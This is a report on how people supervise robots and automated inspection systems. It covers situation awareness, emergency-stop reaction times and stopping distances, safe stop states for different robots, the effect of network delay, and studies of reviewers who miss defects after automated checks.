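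Viewing people as dividing limited attention among tasks seems more useful than viewing them as careless. Telling a busy worker to watch the robot more closely takes attention from something else, so a manager who gives that instruction should be able to say what the worker can neglect.

### People who only watch lose track of the situation

People find it harder to notice an error when they no longer know what the machine is doing. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the out-of-the-loop problem, people struggle to take over when automation fails because they have lost situation awareness, skill or both.

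In an experiment published in 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants carry out a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. After the program failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. People who had kept an intermediate amount of control had better awareness than those who had left the task to the program. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the change from actively working through the information to passively receiving it.

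As a robot takes over more of the work, its supervisor may need more time to understand an error and decide what to do.

Automation also lets people turn to other tasks. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that when drivers did tasks unrelated to driving, their situation awareness was worse than in manual driving. This happened with both adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed and distance, and highly automated driving. However, drivers using cruise control still have to watch the road, while those in highly automated cars can look away.

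There is less evidence about loss of skill. Endsley and Kiris name possible loss of skill as one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, but their results are about awareness. A short experiment cannot reproduce what happens to a welder or surgeon who hardly practises for years, so this part of Bainbridge's argument needs evidence from people at work.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

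If people lose awareness as machines take over, more automation should improve routine work but make failures harder to handle. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They base it on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

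The meta-analysis divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher when a system does more within a stage or extends to later stages. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by measured result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means the result always rose with the degree of automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

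| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the person has to take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the other three passed it. A correlation between rankings does not show how much worse people performed, because a delay of half a second and a delay of a minute could receive the same rank.

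The pattern was stronger in six experiments where the higher degree of automation involved choosing the action, not just analysing information. In those experiments the correlation was +0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This suggests that people stay better prepared to take over when they still have to choose what to do, but the figure of −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a takeover.

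Individual experiments also disagreed. Li, Wickens and colleagues tested people controlling a simulated robotic arm with automation at different stages. Their experiment had the clearest trade-off in the meta-analysis. With more automation, ordinary performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness also fell. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber used another control task and found that more automation went with better awareness and a higher workload. People in such experiments may have to work harder to follow a complicated system, which also keeps them informed.

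Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised procedure system, which had one manual version and three degrees of automation, guided the operators through tests of the plant's pressure relief system. More automation did not make the operators worse at dealing with a valve that failed to close, and their situation awareness scores improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

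Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the automated procedure system kept working. To test the effect, the procedure system itself should have failed, for example by suggesting a wrong step.
- The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered. It did not measure whether they knew what those readings were at the time.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
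- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The study had no measure of ordinary performance, so it could not compare ordinary work with work after a failure.

The objection about the valve matters most for robots, because the robot is the automation that fails. When a valve sticks, reliable software can still help the operator handle the emergency, but a supervisor can't count on that help from a robot that has misjudged its own position.

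The nuclear study still exposes a weakness in the older evidence. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex technological systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, and they doubted that experimental data could predict performance in them. Trained crews also have colleagues, procedures and years of experience, which students in a laboratory lack.

The two researchers reopened the argument in 2024. They used several airline accidents to show how complicated real automation failures are, and questioned how experimenters define such failures. One critic replied that their nuclear study could not refute the lumberjack effect because of limitations in its method. Another commentator recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data support the absence of an effect. Neither side has produced the decisive experiment, in which trained professionals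 do realistic work and the automation itself fails. Johnson (2025) nevertheless presents the trade-off as clear in a paper on human-centred industrial systems, but the evidence on experienced operators does not support that certainty.

### An experiment with a remote robot arm

Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023) studied the problem with a real robot in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Thirteen people used a hand-held controller and two camera views to make a remote arm pick up objects and put each in the box of the matching colour. They did this in three ways. Under manual control, they controlled every movement of the arm. Under shared control, they steered the arm close to an object or box, and the robot did the precise grasping or placing. Under supervisory control, the robot did the whole task, and the person confirmed or corrected its actions.

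The robot's automatic actions contained no errors in the first part of the experiment.

| Average | Manual control | Shared control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the task | 116 seconds | 83 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Workload score from a questionnaire | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Share of the task spent looking at the relevant parts of the screen | 71% | 63% | 48% |
| Physical engagement, estimated from arm posture | 76% | 82% | 19% |

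Supervisory control was faster and easier, and 12 of the 13 participants liked it best. The participants also looked away for about half of a task that lasted less than a minute. The robot was reliable, so they didn't need to look all the time, and they relaxed almost at once, not after long hours of watching.

In the second part, the researchers put one to three errors into the six actions of each task. In a sequence error, the robot went to the wrong object or box. In a grasp or place error, it missed the object or put it down in the wrong position. Participants had to correct an error before they confirmed the grasp or placement, or the task counted as a failure.

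Participants failed 5 of 78 tasks under shared control and 7 of 78 under supervisory control. These numbers are too small to show that one arrangement is safer. Some participants said that shared control kept them more engaged and helped them detect and respond to errors, but overall task performance was better under supervisory control.

More errors generally made the work slower and more tiring. With three sequence errors, participants took significantly longer, moved the arm farther and had a higher physical workload under both arrangements. With three grasp or place errors, this happened only under supervisory control. Sequence errors usually took more effort to correct, because the arm had to travel to a different object or box. Mental workload, estimated from pupil size and eye movements, did not differ significantly between one, two and three errors.

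When the robot made occasional errors, 12 of the 13 participants still preferred supervisory control. When errors were frequent, five preferred it and five preferred manual control. Participants were also more willing to use the automation if its errors were easy to correct. One said that higher autonomy left them free to concentrate on other duties even when the robot was unreliable, but Parasuraman and colleagues found that having other duties made people miss failures.

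The low number of failed tasks is weak evidence of how well people would supervise a good industrial robot. Most participants were experienced video game players, the tasks were short, and nobody had other work to do. At least one action in six went wrong, so participants had good reason to expect errors, and an error became final only if they confirmed the action. Errors are much harder to catch when a robot makes only one every 10,000 movements and does not wait for approval.

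## How long does a person have, and does stopping the robot make things safe?

A person who notices a robot's error can still respond too late, or leave the robot in a dangerous state by stopping it. The effect of an intervention depends on how much time the person has and whether the robot can reach a safe state in that time. A person may have only a second to stop a factory arm, but the arm is usually safe once it is still. There may be more time to respond to a drone's error, but the drone will fall if its motors stop.

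### How far an arm travels before it stops

Suppose a person needs 1.0 second to notice that an arm is moving wrongly and press the stop button, and the arm then brakes evenly for 0.2 seconds. The arm keeps its full speed for the first second and averages half that speed while it brakes, so

distance = speed × (1.0 + 0.2 / 2) = speed × 1.1

At 1 metre a second, the arm travels 1.1 metres before it stops, so it would hit a worker standing 30 centimetres away. At 0.25 metres a second, it travels 27.5 centimetres and would stop 2.5 centimetres short of the worker.

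Most of that distance comes from the person's response. Even if the slower arm could stop instantly, it would travel 25 centimetres before anyone pressed the button. The rest depends on the arm and its load. *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, from the robot manufacturer Epson, gives separate figures for different speeds, loads and arm extensions, so a factory that fits a heavier gripper may need to recalculate the distance.

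The slower speed in this example is the usual limit for manual teaching, in which a worker programs the arm's movements with a hand-held control called a teach pendant. The worker has to stand near the arm, inside the fence, so the fence cannot protect them. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives the limit as 250 millimetres a second and describes it as slow enough for a person to avoid hazardous contact.

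The calculation supports that claim only narrowly. The arm would hit a worker leaning in to within 20 centimetres, and one standing 30 centimetres away who took 1.2 seconds to respond. It would hit others sooner if they were moving towards it.

### How quickly people stop a robot that moves unexpectedly

Researchers tested such limits in the 1980s and early 1990s. In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987) asked nine men to watch a robot arm move repeatedly to a target and back, and to hit an emergency button if it went too far. The arm went too far three times in every 20 to 30 movements.

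| Arm speed | Average reaction time | Average distance past the target |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | about 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | about 0.31 s | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | about 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

Tripling the speed less than doubled the distance, because the men found it easier to see a fast arm overshoot. But they had practised, knew which error to expect and saw it often. A programmer concentrating on a weld is unlikely to respond in a third of a second.

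Helander and colleagues also report an earlier Japanese experiment with a more surprising error, in which participants pressed a button to raise the robot's arm and it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop, but a response two standard deviations slower would take 1.42 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 14 centimetres a second travels just under 20 centimetres, and one moving at the usual limit of 25 centimetres a second travels more than 35. The Japanese researchers assumed that a worker's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the robot, and Japan's industrial safety association recommended the lower speed. Helander and colleagues call the usual limit "clearly arbitrary".

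Working conditions also affect how far a robot moves before a person stops it. In *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion*, Beauchamp (1989) tested five students and four industrial workers who did another task while monitoring a robot arm. The arm travelled farther when it moved faster, when the other task was more demanding, and when the movement began at the edge of their vision. It also travelled farther in very dim light (10 lux), but raising the light above 100 lux did not reduce the distance further.

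Beauchamp recommended a speed limit of 17 centimetres a second for robots working near people without a dead-man switch, a control that stops the robot when the person lets go. Someone 20 centimetres away would then have about 1.2 seconds before contact, compared with 0.8 seconds at the usual limit.

*Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged* (Fukaya, 1993), a Japanese study, examined how waiting and doing other work affect response time. In a preliminary test, participants kept a hand on a small robot so they could feel it start. They responded in 0.39 seconds on average when they waited less than 10 seconds with nothing else to do and a hand on the stop button. The average rose to 0.92 seconds when they read for two to three minutes with that hand away from the button.

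Fukaya then tested nine people aged 64 to 75 and four aged 22 to 24 with a larger industrial robot. While reading numbers aloud, participants responded in 0.27 seconds on average if they were touching the robot and 0.36 seconds if they had to see it move. People touching the robot notice when it pulls on their hand, even if they are looking elsewhere.

The larger robot's arm could move horizontally at 1 metre a second, so it would cross half a metre, roughly an arm's length, in 0.5 seconds. To allow for slow responses, Fukaya added three standard deviations to the average reaction times. By this measure, people who only had to watch the robot needed about 0.5 seconds, whatever their age. When they did mental arithmetic while feeling for the robot's movement, the younger group needed 0.56 seconds and the older group 0.86, so both would have been too late even if the robot needed no time to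 brake. The estimates for slow responses are rough because there were only 13 participants, but they show why an average reaction time is a poor basis for a safety limit.

Averages also leave out people who never respond. When Fukaya's participants had to rely on hearing the small robot start, they failed to react in 30 per cent of trials at half a metre and in 50 per cent at one and a half metres. Helander and colleagues calculate the risk of injury by adding the probability of responding too late to the probability of wrongly deciding there is no danger. If 5 per cent of responses come too late and people overlook another 30 per cent of the errors, the total risk is 35 per cent, and a faster stop button can reduce only the 5 per cent.

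### Getting a hand to the stop control

The time to reach a button depends on its distance and size. Helander and colleagues use Fitts' law, a formula for aimed hand movements:

movement time = k × log₂(distance / button size + 0.5)

The constant k is about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. If it is 0.1, a person needs 0.34 seconds to reach a 3-centimetre button that is 30 centimetres away, and 0.13 seconds if the button is 6 centimetres away. A robot arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 5 centimetres less before the person reached the closer button.

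The exact position of an emergency stop button on the pendant matters less than having the button there at all. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed 12 men using two button sizes at ten positions. Depending on the design, they took an average of 0.11 to 0.17 seconds to press the button after noticing the error and lifting their fingers from a touch pad. They were fastest with the larger button on the front of the pendant. A robot arm moving at the teaching speed limit would travel about 1.5 centimetres further with the slowest design than with the fastest.

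With a three-position enabling switch, the worker doesn't have to reach for a stop button. The worker holds the switch, which is often built into the teach pendant, in its middle position while the robot moves. The robot stops if the worker either lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. OSHA's guide requires workers inside the fence in manual mode to use this switch in addition to the speed limit.

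The switch still depends on the worker noticing the movement, unless the robot knocks it out of their hand. Fukaya tried to avoid this problem by mounting a stop button on the robot's arm, under the worker's hand, so that a sudden movement would press it. Participants responded slightly faster, but they still had to press the button themselves, and one complained that keeping an arm in position was tiring.

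Together, these experiments support limiting a robot arm to less than 25 centimetres a second when someone is working within 30 centimetres of it, at least if there is no enabling switch. The case for this lower limit is less clear with a switch, because none of the experiments measured how quickly people release one.

### Time budgets for drones, surgery and cracks

For other robots, the time a person has is roughly the distance to the harm divided by the speed of approach. The values below are illustrative assumptions, and real values vary widely.

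| Situation | Distance left | Speed | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm approaching a worker during teaching | 30 cm | 25 cm/s | 1.2 seconds |
| Drone drifting towards a bridge girder | 2 m | 1 m/s | 2 seconds |
| Surgical instrument slipping towards a blood vessel | 5 mm | 10 mm/s | 0.5 seconds |
| Crack growing towards a dangerous length | 18 mm | 1 mm a month | 18 months |

If the drone's pilot takes 1.0 second to respond and the drone then slows evenly to a halt in half a second, it stops 75 centimetres from the girder. If a gust pushes the drone at 2 metres a second, it travels 2 metres before the pilot responds and hits the girder at full speed. Flying farther from the structure gives the pilot more time but may make small cracks harder to see.

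The surgeon has about as much time as the average participant in the Japanese experiment took to press a button, so a typical response could come too late. A surgeon steering the instrument can correct it without reaching for a button, but not if the instrument has stopped following the hand. Moving more slowly near the vessel is better protection, because at 2 millimetres a second the time to respond rises to 2.5 seconds.

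With the crack, reaction speed matters far less than whether anyone looks at the images again before the available time runs out. If the robot photographed the crack but left it out of its report, an engineer has months to find it in the images. A second inspection after 12 months gives another chance to find it, but one after 24 months comes too late. The straight-line estimate may also overstate the time available, because cracks under repeated loading tend to grow faster as they lengthen.

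### What "stop" means to a machine

A stop command may or may not cut a robot's power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts the power at once, and brakes or friction bring the machine to rest | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, and the control system then cuts the power | Off |
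| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control | On |

A Category 0 stop doesn't rely on the motors to slow the arm, which is useful if motor control has failed, but the arm may leave its planned path as it comes to rest. A Category 1 stop can keep the arm on its path, provided motor control still works.

An emergency stop must use category 0 or 1. A protective stop comes from the machine's own safety system, for example when a worker opens a gate, and in some applications it can use category 2. OSHA's guide describes a robot that stands still with its motors powered while a worker is nearby, then resumes automatically once its sensors confirm that everyone has left. If the robot moves when it should be still, the safety system stops it immediately. This saves time and wear, but a worker could mistake a waiting robot for one that is switched off.

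### When stopping creates a new danger

A fixed arm is usually safe when its brakes hold it still, but it can be dangerous without power. OSHA warns that a leaking hydraulic line can let an arm drop onto a worker. A plain stop may be the wrong command for robots that fly, balance or work inside a patient.

| Robot | What can happen after a power cut | Safer alternative | What the alternative needs |
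|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | It falls | Hover, return or land under control | Battery charge, a known position and a clear path |
| Crawler | It stays out of reach or blocks a pipe | Drive out or let someone pull it out | Grip on the surface or a strong cable |
| Surgical instrument | Its jaws may stay closed on tissue | Hold still, then release and withdraw | A clear view and a way to open the jaws |
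| Legged robot | It collapses | Sit, crouch or lean on a support | Power, working legs and a few seconds |

A drone whose motors stop 20 metres up reaches the ground in about two seconds at roughly 70 kilometres an hour. Hovering avoids the fall but drains the battery, and under a bridge the drone may lose the satellite signals it uses to hold its position. Many drones begin an automatic return by climbing to a set height, which would send one flying under a bridge into the deck. The operator therefore has to choose the safe state for each site before take-off.

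Stopping a crawler on the floor of an empty tank is safe at first, but it becomes dangerous if someone later has to enter the confined space to fetch it. Reversing the crawler the way it came may be better, unless it stopped because of a damaged track. A crawler on a steel wall can stay there without power if permanent magnets hold it, but one that relies on powered suction may fall.

The surgeon has to know what a surgical instrument's jaws are doing before deciding whether to open them. If they are clamping a vessel, opening them could restart bleeding. If the patient moves, keeping them closed could tear tissue. The robot should first hold its position. The team can then secure the vessel, open the jaws, by hand if necessary, and watch the instrument as they withdraw it. They may have to finish the operation with another technique.

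Factory robots need similar planning when they stop halfway through a job. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states for a robot that loses its permission to act, then withdraw that permission at random moments and compare the robot's behaviour with the plan. Random timing matters because a robot that stops safely with an empty gripper may not stop safely while lifting a hot part. Gill-Lakhowal also wants engineers to record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, which is part of S in the time condition.

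A better safe state can take longer to reach. If a legged robot needs two seconds to sit down, it may keep moving towards a person during that time. Cutting its power might stop its steps sooner but make it fall on them. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall could hit someone more than 1.5 metres away as it falls, so keeping people out of its reach may protect them better than any method of stopping it.

### Safety standards for robots that have to balance

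In a report on humanoid robots, the engineering association IEEE (2025) points out that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active control. The British standards body BSI lists three gaps in existing standards: ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively; ISO 10218, on industrial robots, does not cover the risks of moving around; and ISO 13482, on service robots, does not cover industrial settings.

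The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026, the standard was a committee draft under consultation, an early stage when experts can still change its requirements. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into a workplace.

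Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation trade association A3, has said the aim is to publish the standard around May 2028. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026), she called the 36-month schedule fast for a standard and said the new risks this one has to address include falls after a power loss. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part.

The draft standard excludes legged robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, and those used outside industrial settings, such as medical robots. It also does not cover the particular hazards of nuclear sites and explosive atmospheres, so a legged robot that inspects a gas plant could meet the future standard and still need further safety measures.

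### When delay rules out remote intervention

When a person works over a network, the time condition also has to include L, the combined delay of the picture and the command:

N + D + A + S + L < B

As before, N, D and A are the times to notice, decide and act, S is the time to reach a safe state, and B is the time budget.

For the arm at the start of this section, each second of delay adds another second of travel at full speed. To stop the arm within a given distance, its speed must therefore stay below

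distance / (1.1 + L)

With 30 centimetres available, the speed limit is 27 centimetres a second if there is no delay. A link through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, adds roughly half a second for the picture and command together, which lowers the limit to 19 centimetres a second. For an arm on the Moon, the radio round trip takes about 2.6 seconds, and the limit falls to 8 centimetres a second.

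Once the delay equals the budget, even an instant reaction comes too late. The surgical instrument in the earlier example would reach the vessel in half a second, so a surgeon using that satellite link could not prevent the injury. The drone pilot could still avoid a collision, but the drone would stop only 25 centimetres from the girder. Network delay also varies. A link whose delay averages 0.1 seconds but sometimes reaches a full second is safe only if the robot moves slowly enough for the longer delay.

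If the connection fails completely, the robot has to act on its own. It usually waits a set time before treating a missing signal as a lost connection. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels another 25 centimetres during a one-second wait. A shorter wait reduces the distance but causes more needless stops. The automatic response must also suit the robot.

Operators can cope with long delays by moving the robot a short way, stopping, and waiting for a new picture before they continue. The delay then slows the work without adding danger, as long as each step is too short to cause harm. This approach fails when the situation keeps changing while the robot waits, such as when wind pushes a drone or a blood vessel bleeds. In those cases, the robot itself or a person beside it has to make the correction.

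## How do people catch the errors of inspection robots?

The supervisor of an inspection robot has to get the robot around the structure and back, and check what it found. Problems with the robot's movement, such as a crawler getting stuck against a ladder, usually show on a screen while there is still time to act, but errors in the findings, such as a crack missing from the report, may not show anywhere.

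### What the operator of a remote robot sees

A drone pilot inspecting a bridge usually watches the live camera picture, the height and the battery charge, and can often see the drone itself until it flies behind a pier. The operator of a tank crawler sees only what is in front of the camera and within reach of the crawler's lamps, and may not notice a cable snagged behind the crawler until the crawler stops moving.

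Operators in the nuclear industry often don't know what a site should look like. Lopez Pulgarin, Hopper and colleagues, in *From Traditional Robotic Deployments towards Assisted Robotic Deployments in Nuclear Decommissioning*, explain that drawings and records of old facilities are often incomplete or out of date. If a robot stops two metres short of a wall, it may have made an error or met a pipe that the drawing leaves out. Teams therefore first survey the site, often with a robot that carries cameras, laser scanners and radiation sensors. During the work, operators may have to make sense of poor video while controlling several arms at once.

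Operators practise on full-size mock-ups, which can have extra camera views that the real site will lack. These views help engineers develop the robot, but operators who learn to spot errors from them may do worse at the real site.

The view can be just as poor at close range. In *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026) describe robots that sort radioactive waste inside gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with small and often clouded windows. They argue that more cameras alone won't be enough, and that operators have to look from different angles through a clear area or find other ways to judge distance. Small errors can grow if nobody notices them. For example, an arm that grips a sharp object badly may tear its protective sleeve, which exposes its parts to radiation and could let radioactive material escape.

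A robot that gets stuck in a radioactive area may become waste that someone has to remove. Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues give two rules of thumb for any deployment: "do not make the situation worse" and "do not get stuck". They add that most countries, including the United Kingdom, require the operator to have complete control of a remote vehicle or tool during decommissioning. Nuclear operators therefore mostly steer their robots, which avoids the difficulty of taking over from a robot that was acting alone.

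If the link to the robot fails, the operator can't see or correct its errors, and has to work out where it was, what it will do by itself and how to get it back. A drone may hover or fly home automatically, with the risks described earlier. A crew may be able to pull a crawler out by its cable. In a radioactive cell, people may be unable to go in and fetch the robot. If only the picture fails, the robot may still receive commands, and an operator who doesn't realise the picture has frozen may keep steering by it.

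A lost link can also leave a gap in the inspection. A drone flying at half a metre a second passes 10 metres of girder during a 20-second interruption. An engineer can check that stretch later if the drone stored its pictures on board, but if it only transmitted them, someone has to fly the stretch again. The gap is easy to overlook because a report that lists only defects looks the same whether the girder was sound or was never inspected.

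### When people step in to help a travelling robot

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* reports an experiment in which 27 staff and doctoral students at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. The screen showed a growing 3D map, the robot's planned path, its camera images and its status. The aim was to explore as much of each tunnel as possible within a time limit.

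The researchers had planned a failure in each tunnel. In all but one, the robot got stuck in a narrow passage, at a dead end, or near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. In the remaining tunnel, it kept moving but went back along a long stretch it had already explored and ignored a shorter, unexplored one. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The run then ended, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

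| | Novices | Intermediate users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| When they intervened | Earliest | Nearer the planned failure | Nearer the planned failure |
| Area explored, compared with the robot alone | No significant difference | Larger | Larger |
| Average confidence in their interventions, out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while more experienced users gave it time to free itself. One intermediate user waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem in that time, and one experienced user thought that waiting longer might have made the intervention unnecessary.

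Experienced users also pointed the robot away from the place where it would fail, while the others often pointed it in an unhelpful direction. In one tunnel, novices and intermediate users sent the robot into the narrow passage that would trap it. Novices were still the most confident, but only 19 of the 27 participants gave usable confidence ratings.

The robot did better alone than with human help in the tunnel where it turned back. Nothing looked wrong until late in the run, when the robot made the bad turn. Only a few participants recognised and corrected the error. Others who intervened probably interrupted the robot while it was exploring well. This suggests that people may overlook a movement error if the robot keeps moving smoothly.

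All but two participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most preferred the robot to ask rather than deciding for themselves when to step in. The researchers suggest giving novices more prompts and interrupting experts less, but participants' level of experience made no significant difference to whether they preferred the robot to ask. Requests for help have the same limit as automatic alerts, because a robot that doesn't recognise a wasteful detour would not ask for help.

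The experiment used recorded runs, so participants never saw the effect of an intervention and could not try again. Only five participants were experienced users. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, although someone who is quick to intervene in one tunnel is likely to be quick in the next. If so, the differences between the groups look more certain than they are. The finding that only some interventions help is more believable, because Robinson and colleagues, whom the researchers cite, found the same with expert operators in an earlier study of 16 real search-and-rescue missions.

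### Why a missed defect gives no cue

Suppose a drone takes 10,000 pictures of a bridge, and its software marks 50 of them as showing cracks. Ten of the marks are wrong because the software mistook shadows for cracks. At a minute per picture, an engineer can check all 50 in less than an hour and throw out the ten. If the software also missed five cracks, finding them could mean checking all 9,950 unmarked pictures, which would take about 166 hours at the same pace.

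When a robot reports a defect that isn't there, someone can catch the error by checking the reported location. To find a defect that the robot missed, people have to search everything again, which is the work the robot was supposed to save.

This also affects what people learn about the robot. After a year, the engineer knows that a fifth of the software's marks are wrong, but can't tell how often it misses cracks unless some of them are found another way. The software may seem overcautious when it is actually missing one crack in nine. Complacency is especially likely here because people see only some of the software's errors in their own work.

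### Searching circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people search for defects less well after a robot has checked for them. The 42 students in their analysis examined 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked components, scratches and soldering faults. Each picture was blurred except inside a small square that the participant moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of the board each person had looked at.

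Some participants worked alone. The others believed they were double-checking boards that an industrial robot arm had already inspected, and they saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The arm actually inspected nothing, and the researchers had prepared the marks. All 72 defects were marked in the first three quarters of the experiment, but five of the 24 defects in the last quarter were not.

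People working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects that the robot had left out, missing about 15 per cent. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3, missing about 34 per cent.

Both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each board and spent similar amounts of time on it, about 19 seconds per picture at the start and 11 near the end. Both said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If that is right, a manager cannot time reviewers or count the pictures they open to tell whether they are paying attention.

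The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The comparison is based on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a test for a difference only in the expected direction. A test for a difference in either direction gives about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The robot's marks also seem to have improved the overall result. People working alone found about 80 per cent of defects, so they would have missed about five of the 24 in the last quarter. The robot and the person together missed fewer than two, provided the person didn't delete any correct marks. A factory that puts a robot before its human inspector may therefore let fewer faulty boards through, but the human check will be less effective than the inspector's record of working alone would suggest.

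### Over-reliance on automated defect reports

Engineers use non-destructive testing to look for defects inside a part without damaging it, for example with ultrasound or electric currents. In mechanised testing, a machine moves the sensor and people evaluate the recorded data, sometimes with software that lists possible defects. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, the psychologist Bertović (2016) studied how trainee inspectors check such a list.

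In an experiment by Bertović, 68 trainees examined seven images of welds from containers for spent nuclear fuel. The images contained 36 signs of real defects. Each trainee also received a report listing the position and size of every defect that software had supposedly found. Bertović had put seven errors into the reports.

| Error in the report | Number of errors | Average number that trainees accepted |
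|---|---|---|
| Missed defect | 3 | 1.75 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 |

The trainees accepted just over half of the errors, and every trainee accepted at least one. They accepted false alarms almost as often as missed defects, even though each false alarm came with a location, which made it easier to catch if someone checked.

Many trainees didn't look closely. Of the 44 whose screens were recorded, only 57 per cent zoomed in on all 36 defects and 39 per cent measured them all, although they had been told to do both. Those who accepted two or three of the missed defects had zoomed in and measured less often than the others.

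About 71 per cent of the trainees also replaced at least one correct size with a wrong one. Their checking raised the share of defects reported from 91 to 94 per cent, but lowered the share with the correct size from 94 to 86 per cent. A defect's size often determines whether a part is acceptable. Bertović thinks the trainees may have misunderstood the rule for measuring or made mistakes in the spreadsheet, so the sizing errors may have come more from the task than from distrust of the software.

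Bertović told half of the trainees that the software was almost always correct and the other half that it was not always correct. This made no difference to how they rated its performance afterwards. Their own experience may have mattered more. Trainees who caught an error early accepted 2.9 of the seven errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who caught their first error later. More careful trainees would both catch errors sooner and accept fewer of them, so the early discovery may not have caused the difference. But if it did, people who use very reliable software may be especially likely to accept its errors, because they may work for months before they see it fail.

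No group in the experiment examined the images without a report, so some trainees might have missed the same defects anyway. But trainees who accepted more of the report's errors also tended to check less, which makes over-reliance a plausible explanation. The reports were also wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a factory, and experienced inspectors might behave differently.

### Does marking cracks on the video help?

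Software can also mark possible defects on live video while a person drives the robot. *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kim, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six people and a small wheeled robot. Participants drove the robot around an enclosure for three minutes and counted the cracks in printed pictures of concrete on the walls. They did this once with plain video and once with software that drew green boxes around possible cracks.

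Average accuracy rose from 60 per cent with plain video to 90 per cent with the boxes, and every participant improved. Their average rating of the task's mental demand fell from 7.8 to 3.2 out of 10, but frustration hardly changed. Participants liked the boxes, but false alarms and a short delay in the picture distracted them from driving.

Kim and colleagues did not run a statistical test. If the boxes made no difference and each person was equally likely to do better or worse, the chance of all six improving would be 1 in 64. Half the participants used the boxes first, and the researchers moved the pictures between trials, so practice is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that boxes help people find cracks while driving a robot.

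The two trials don't support the paper's broader suggestion that such a system could outperform traditional manual inspection, because in both trials participants drove a robot and watched its video instead of walking up to the concrete and looking at it, as an inspector traditionally would. The "manual" trial may have been difficult mainly because participants had to steer and search at the same time.

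The scoring is also a problem, because participants reported a total number of cracks and the accuracy figures seem to depend on that number. Someone who found seven of ten cracks but also counted two stains would report nine and appear 90 per cent accurate. The paper also does not separate the cracks that the software marked from those it missed, so it cannot show whether the boxes made people overlook unmarked cracks, as the robot's marks may have done in the circuit board experiment.

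Printed pictures differ greatly from a real wall with stains, shadows and repairs. Bertovic, Given and Lehleitner (2022) note in *First insights into the human-related risks of tunnel inspection* that researchers also know less about how people inspect concrete than about how they inspect metal parts, and that inspectors' results always vary to some extent.
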